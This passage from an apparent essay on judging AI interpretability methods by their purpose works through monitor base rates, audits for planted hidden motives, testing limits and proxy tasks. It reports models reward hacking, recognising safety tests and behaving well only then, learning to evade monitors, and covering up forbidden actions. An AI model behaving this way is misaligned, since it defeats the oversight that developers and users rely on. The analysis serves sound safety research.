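
Parker holds that a model must suit its target, user, method, circumstances and purpose together. Very accurate equations may explain nothing to users who can't pick out the important part from the complications. An idealisation may be harmless when a simulation starts from precise data but amplify the errors when the data are rough.

The assumption that sentiment lies along a straight line was good enough for Lyngbaek and colleagues to rank texts. It would be a poor basis for controlling the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because swapping the direction seldom changed that model's classification of a real review. Who uses the result matters just as much. An NLA description with the right theme but the wrong names may help a researcher who treats it as a lead, but mislead an official who reads it as a transcript of the model's thoughts.

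Errors can compensate for each other, so judging the assumptions one at a time doesn't work. Weather forecasters correct the known biases in their models' output, so a large error in one component need not count against the forecast. Similarly, a detector that scores legal documents too high may be adequate if its user sets a separate threshold for them. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that climate scientists judged models this way, excluding some or giving them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

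The most direct test of adequacy is to try the model on a sample of the uses it is meant for, but this is often impossible. For example, waiting for a breach at a nuclear reactor is not an acceptable way to find out whether a simulation predicts where the radioactive material will go. Parker suggests testing the simulation on other materials in other places instead, but success there is weak evidence if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills. Auditors of language models have the same difficulty, because they want to know whether a tool would find a hidden goal that arose in ordinary training, but they test it on goals that someone planted.

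Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor standard for evaluating data when the people who generate the data are separate from the people who use it. Wallis's example comes from research on microbes, but interpretability has the same division of labour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained NLAs for several open models, and they couldn't have tested them for every purpose other people would find. Error rates for different kinds of text and claim would help those users more than a single overall score.

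### What five uses demand

People use interpretability methods for at least five purposes that need different assumptions and tolerate different errors.

| Use | Assumption that matters most | Error a user can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Some suggestions are true, and another method can test them | Many false suggestions |
| Debugging a known fault | The supposed cause really affects the fault | A wrong diagnosis, if someone tests the repair |
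| Monitoring for a known kind of bad case | The signal goes on tracking bad cases in new data | Depends on how rare bad cases are |
| Auditing for hidden behaviour | The method would find the behaviour if it existed | False alarms that investigators can check, but few misses |
| Guaranteeing absence | The explanation covers everything that could cause the behaviour on any permitted input | Almost none |

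A false hypothesis wastes only the time it takes to test. If one hypothesis in ten is right and each test takes a day, a discovery takes ten days on average, which is worthwhile if the alternative, such as reading transcripts, takes longer. The method can be quite wrong about the network in other respects and still be useful. For example, an SAE that breaks the circle of weekdays into seven pieces can still lead a researcher to notice that the model represents weekdays. These errors are tolerable only if researchers have another way to test the hypothesis, and for hidden aims there may not be one.

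In debugging, the fault is already visible, so a researcher can make a repair and see whether the fault goes away. The diagnosis doesn't need to describe the rest of the network, or even the whole mechanism behind the fault. The main danger is a repair that hides the fault. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on questions about hacking may be good enough if the purpose is to stop casual users from getting answers, but not if the developer plans to release the weights to people who can retrain the model.

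A monitor needs less than either of these, because it can rely on a direction that the network never uses, as long as the direction keeps tracking the bad cases. But researchers usually measure a monitor's accuracy on one collection of texts, and the direction may not track the bad cases in other texts or after the developer updates the model. Training the model to keep the monitor's reading low would be especially risky, because the model could learn to behave just as badly with different activations.

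### A monitor for one bad case in 10,000

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and one case in 10,000 is bad. A million cases then contain 100 bad ones.

| | Bad cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

The probability that a flagged case is bad is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.0094,$$

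or less than 1%. If the monitor blocked every case it flagged, it would block 105 harmless ones for each bad one.

The same monitor could be very useful for choosing which cases people should read. Reviewers would find 95 of the 100 bad cases by reading about 1% of the total. At two minutes a case, that takes about 336 hours, compared with more than 33,000 to read them all. But if reviewers have time for only 1,000 cases, they need to know whether the bad cases score higher than the false alarms, which the two error rates at a single threshold don't measure.

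To catch the same number of bad cases with half its alarms correct, the monitor could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless cases. A test on 1,000 harmless examples couldn't establish a rate that low, because even a monitor with ten times that rate would raise only about one false alarm on average. A second monitor might help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both monitors would flag the same 90 bad cases and 100 harmless ones. But two probes trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

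A monitor can look far better where bad cases are common than where they are rare. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution, instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The probes caught cases that another language model missed when reading the model's written reasoning, and they worked well outside their training data.

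Three open models cheated in 50–96% of their runs on the benchmarks that Goodfire used. At a rate of 50%, about 99% of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be correct, even with the same two error rates. Goodfire suggests pausing runs in which a model is cheating and repairing the tasks that encourage it, so a false alarm would waste only some computing or an engineer's time. A company that used the same probe to suspend customers would need a much lower false-alarm rate. The acceptable rate also depends on how many transcripts are monitored. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts, where a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean nearly five million false alarms.

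### When an audit finds nothing

An auditor can check each alarm, so misses are the greater worry. Automated auditors with an NLA but no training data discovered the hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 at most 15% of the time. Suppose another model has a 50% chance of having a hidden motive, and the audit would find it 15% of the time if it existed and never report one that didn't. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motive is

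$$\frac{0.85\times0.5}{0.85\times0.5+1\times0.5}\approx 0.46 .$$

The result barely changes the auditor's estimate, even though the tool is several times as good at discovery as the alternatives. Ten independent audits would together find the motive about 80% of the time. In practice the audits would use the same tool and have the same blind spots, so the tenth would add much less than the first.

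Planting behaviours in a model is the only way auditors can directly measure how often they miss something. The measured rate applies to other models only if natural behaviours are about as easy to find as planted ones, and there is little evidence on whether they are.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Guaranteeing that a model will never do something is the most demanding purpose. Consider first what ordinary testing can establish. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. After 3,000 passes and no failures, the highest failure rate that fits the record at 95% confidence is

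$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. That could still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the model would have to pass about three million tests. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 cases, 3,000 tests have only a 26% chance of revealing it.

The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 30 questions in 100 wordings each, and the model always treats the wordings of a question alike, there are effectively only 30 tests and the limit is 9.5%.

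And the limit applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose 1% of the inputs in actual use are of a kind that nobody tried. The model might fail on all of them, so the overall rate could be as high as

$$0.99\times0.001+0.01\approx 0.011,$$

eleven times the original limit. Attackers make this worse because they search for inputs that fail. Some of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap studied seem to work through something like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a particular condition holds. Testing without the right condition could go on indefinitely and find nothing.

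In principle, an explanation of the mechanism could cover inputs nobody has tried, but it would have to be complete, since any part of the computation it leaves out might contain the behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* judged that near-complete explanations of large models were still far out of reach. Its reasons included self-repair and SAE errors that showed no sign of disappearing. A partial explanation can suggest which inputs to test, but it can't support a guarantee.

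### Tests of practical use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team now considers this a mistake. Its SAEs improved on that measure, but nobody could say how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what a smaller error would let an SAE do.

The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few readable SAE features would generalize better than an ordinary probe to data unlike the training data. This was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' text-classification tests, a linear probe also narrowly outperformed the SAE, though those tests used data similar to the training data.

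The team still found SAEs valuable for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. SAEs helped researchers find a hidden goal, and showed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. The team advises using SAEs for discovery, and collecting labelled examples when the concept is already known. It cut back its work on SAEs because it thought they didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them.

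These tests compare a method with the alternative that takes the least effort, rather than with a null model. An SAE probe might do far better on a trained network than on a random one and still not be worth the effort for someone who could fit a logistic regression in a minute.

Shone and Dunlap ran such comparisons for neurons. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using information such as the passages that activated them most, and the neurons needed no further training. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not better than trained classifiers. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Whether neurons are good enough as detectors therefore depends on whether the user has labelled examples. They may be the best choice for a new kind of harm with no labelled examples, where the alternative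 is a keyword search, but a classifier is probably better once someone has labelled enough examples.

Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. The method compares each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, so a developer who has both versions can use it, but an outsider with only the final model can't. None of these results depends on neurons being the network's true units.

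A method that passes one practical test can fail another. NLAs helped auditors, but they didn't help the AI agent that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked to predict the effects of changing a prompt. An auditor needs the relevant idea to appear somewhere in the descriptions, while the agent had to know which of many facts in the prompt made the difference.

### The turn to practical tasks

Its experience with SAEs led Google DeepMind's team to give up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks and instead choose problems by their likely contribution to safety. Each project has a "North Star", a goal that would matter for future AI systems, and a "proxy task", which gives measurable feedback on today's models. Researchers begin with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop new ones only if these fail. They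 can also explore out of curiosity, but aim to look for a proxy task after about two weeks.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had built the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They didn't need to understand most of what was happening inside the model to get this result.

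Even here, the result depends on the assumption that subtracting the vector doesn't make the model behave badly for reasons unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would help rule out general disruption, but not the possibility that the original vector also weakens the model's caution.

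Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly tried to explain networks fully in terms of interpretable components. It now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may no longer reveal enough. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

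Success on a proxy task may not carry over to a new model or to the worst cases. Google DeepMind illustrates this concern with a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly tells itself to lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception altogether. Anthropic's alignment tests are a real example of a proxy that didn't carry over. They were presumably informative about earlier models, but stopped being so when Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise them.

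The team replies that researchers can rarely study future models directly, so the most capable current ones are the best substitute. It recommends that researchers keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal, test on other kinds of data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. Where every available proxy is poor, the team would usually rather wait for more capable models. It also argues that reconstruction error is itself a proxy, and that its connection to safety is less obvious than that of most practical tasks.

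The last reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to return to reconstruction scores, but it doesn't settle how to judge ambitious research, which the team wants to judge by the same practical results as other work. Supporters of complete reverse-engineering could object that their work will produce such results only when it is nearly finished, so this standard assumes what they dispute. The team answers that long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps that researchers can check. It also grants that people confident that advanced AI is far off will feel less urgency, and that more ambitious goals might succeed with enough time.

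How well these replies succeed depends on what the method is used for. If a method stops working on a new model, people using it for debugging will notice because their repairs will fail, but people searching for strategic deception will see no alarms, just as they would if the model were honest. The unwritten reasoning Lindsey points to makes tools that read activations more necessary but also harder to check, because researchers have often confirmed an internal reading by comparing it with what the model wrote.

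### From a faithful explanation to a claim about the world

All five uses concern the network itself. Scientists also explain networks to learn about what the networks predict, such as a disease or the climate. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that however accurately a model predicts a disease, and however faithfully an explanation describes the model, it doesn't follow that the explanation describes how the disease works.

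A scientist tests a model's reliability by comparing its outputs with the outcomes of the phenomenon, and tests an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither test covers how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so improving both scores can't supply that information.

For example, a staircase lamp with two switches might be on when exactly one switch is up, which is the XOR function. A network might predict the lamp's state perfectly by computing whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and an analysis of the network's circuits might report this correctly. The lamp's wiring works differently. Two wires run between the switches, each switch connects to one of them at a time, and the lamp lights when both connect to the same wire, so no part of the wiring detects whether both switches are up.

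The network correctly predicts the lamp for every position of the switches, so more data about the lamp wouldn't reveal the difference. Someone would have to open the wall or cut one of the wires. With one wire cut, the lamp would light in only one of the two positions that used to light it, which we would have no reason to expect from the network's two steps.

Oh and Jin discuss a reply based on work by Durán, who holds that a good record of predictions can justify believing what a model predicts. They accept this, so someone who only wants to know whether the lamp is on can rely on the network, but they deny that the record also justifies a claim about mechanism. Their objection applies to circuits as much as to SHAP scores, because a circuit gives more detail but still describes only the network.

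An explanation can still suggest how the phenomenon might work, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Oh and Jin think even this needs some outside support, because a feature that helps a model predict may be an accident of its training data. In their view, the candidate explanation should fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or be testable by an experiment on the phenomenon. This is compatible with Oh's earlier defence of approximate explanations as a source of hypotheses. Oh and Jin leave open how much outside evidence would establish such a candidate as the mechanism.
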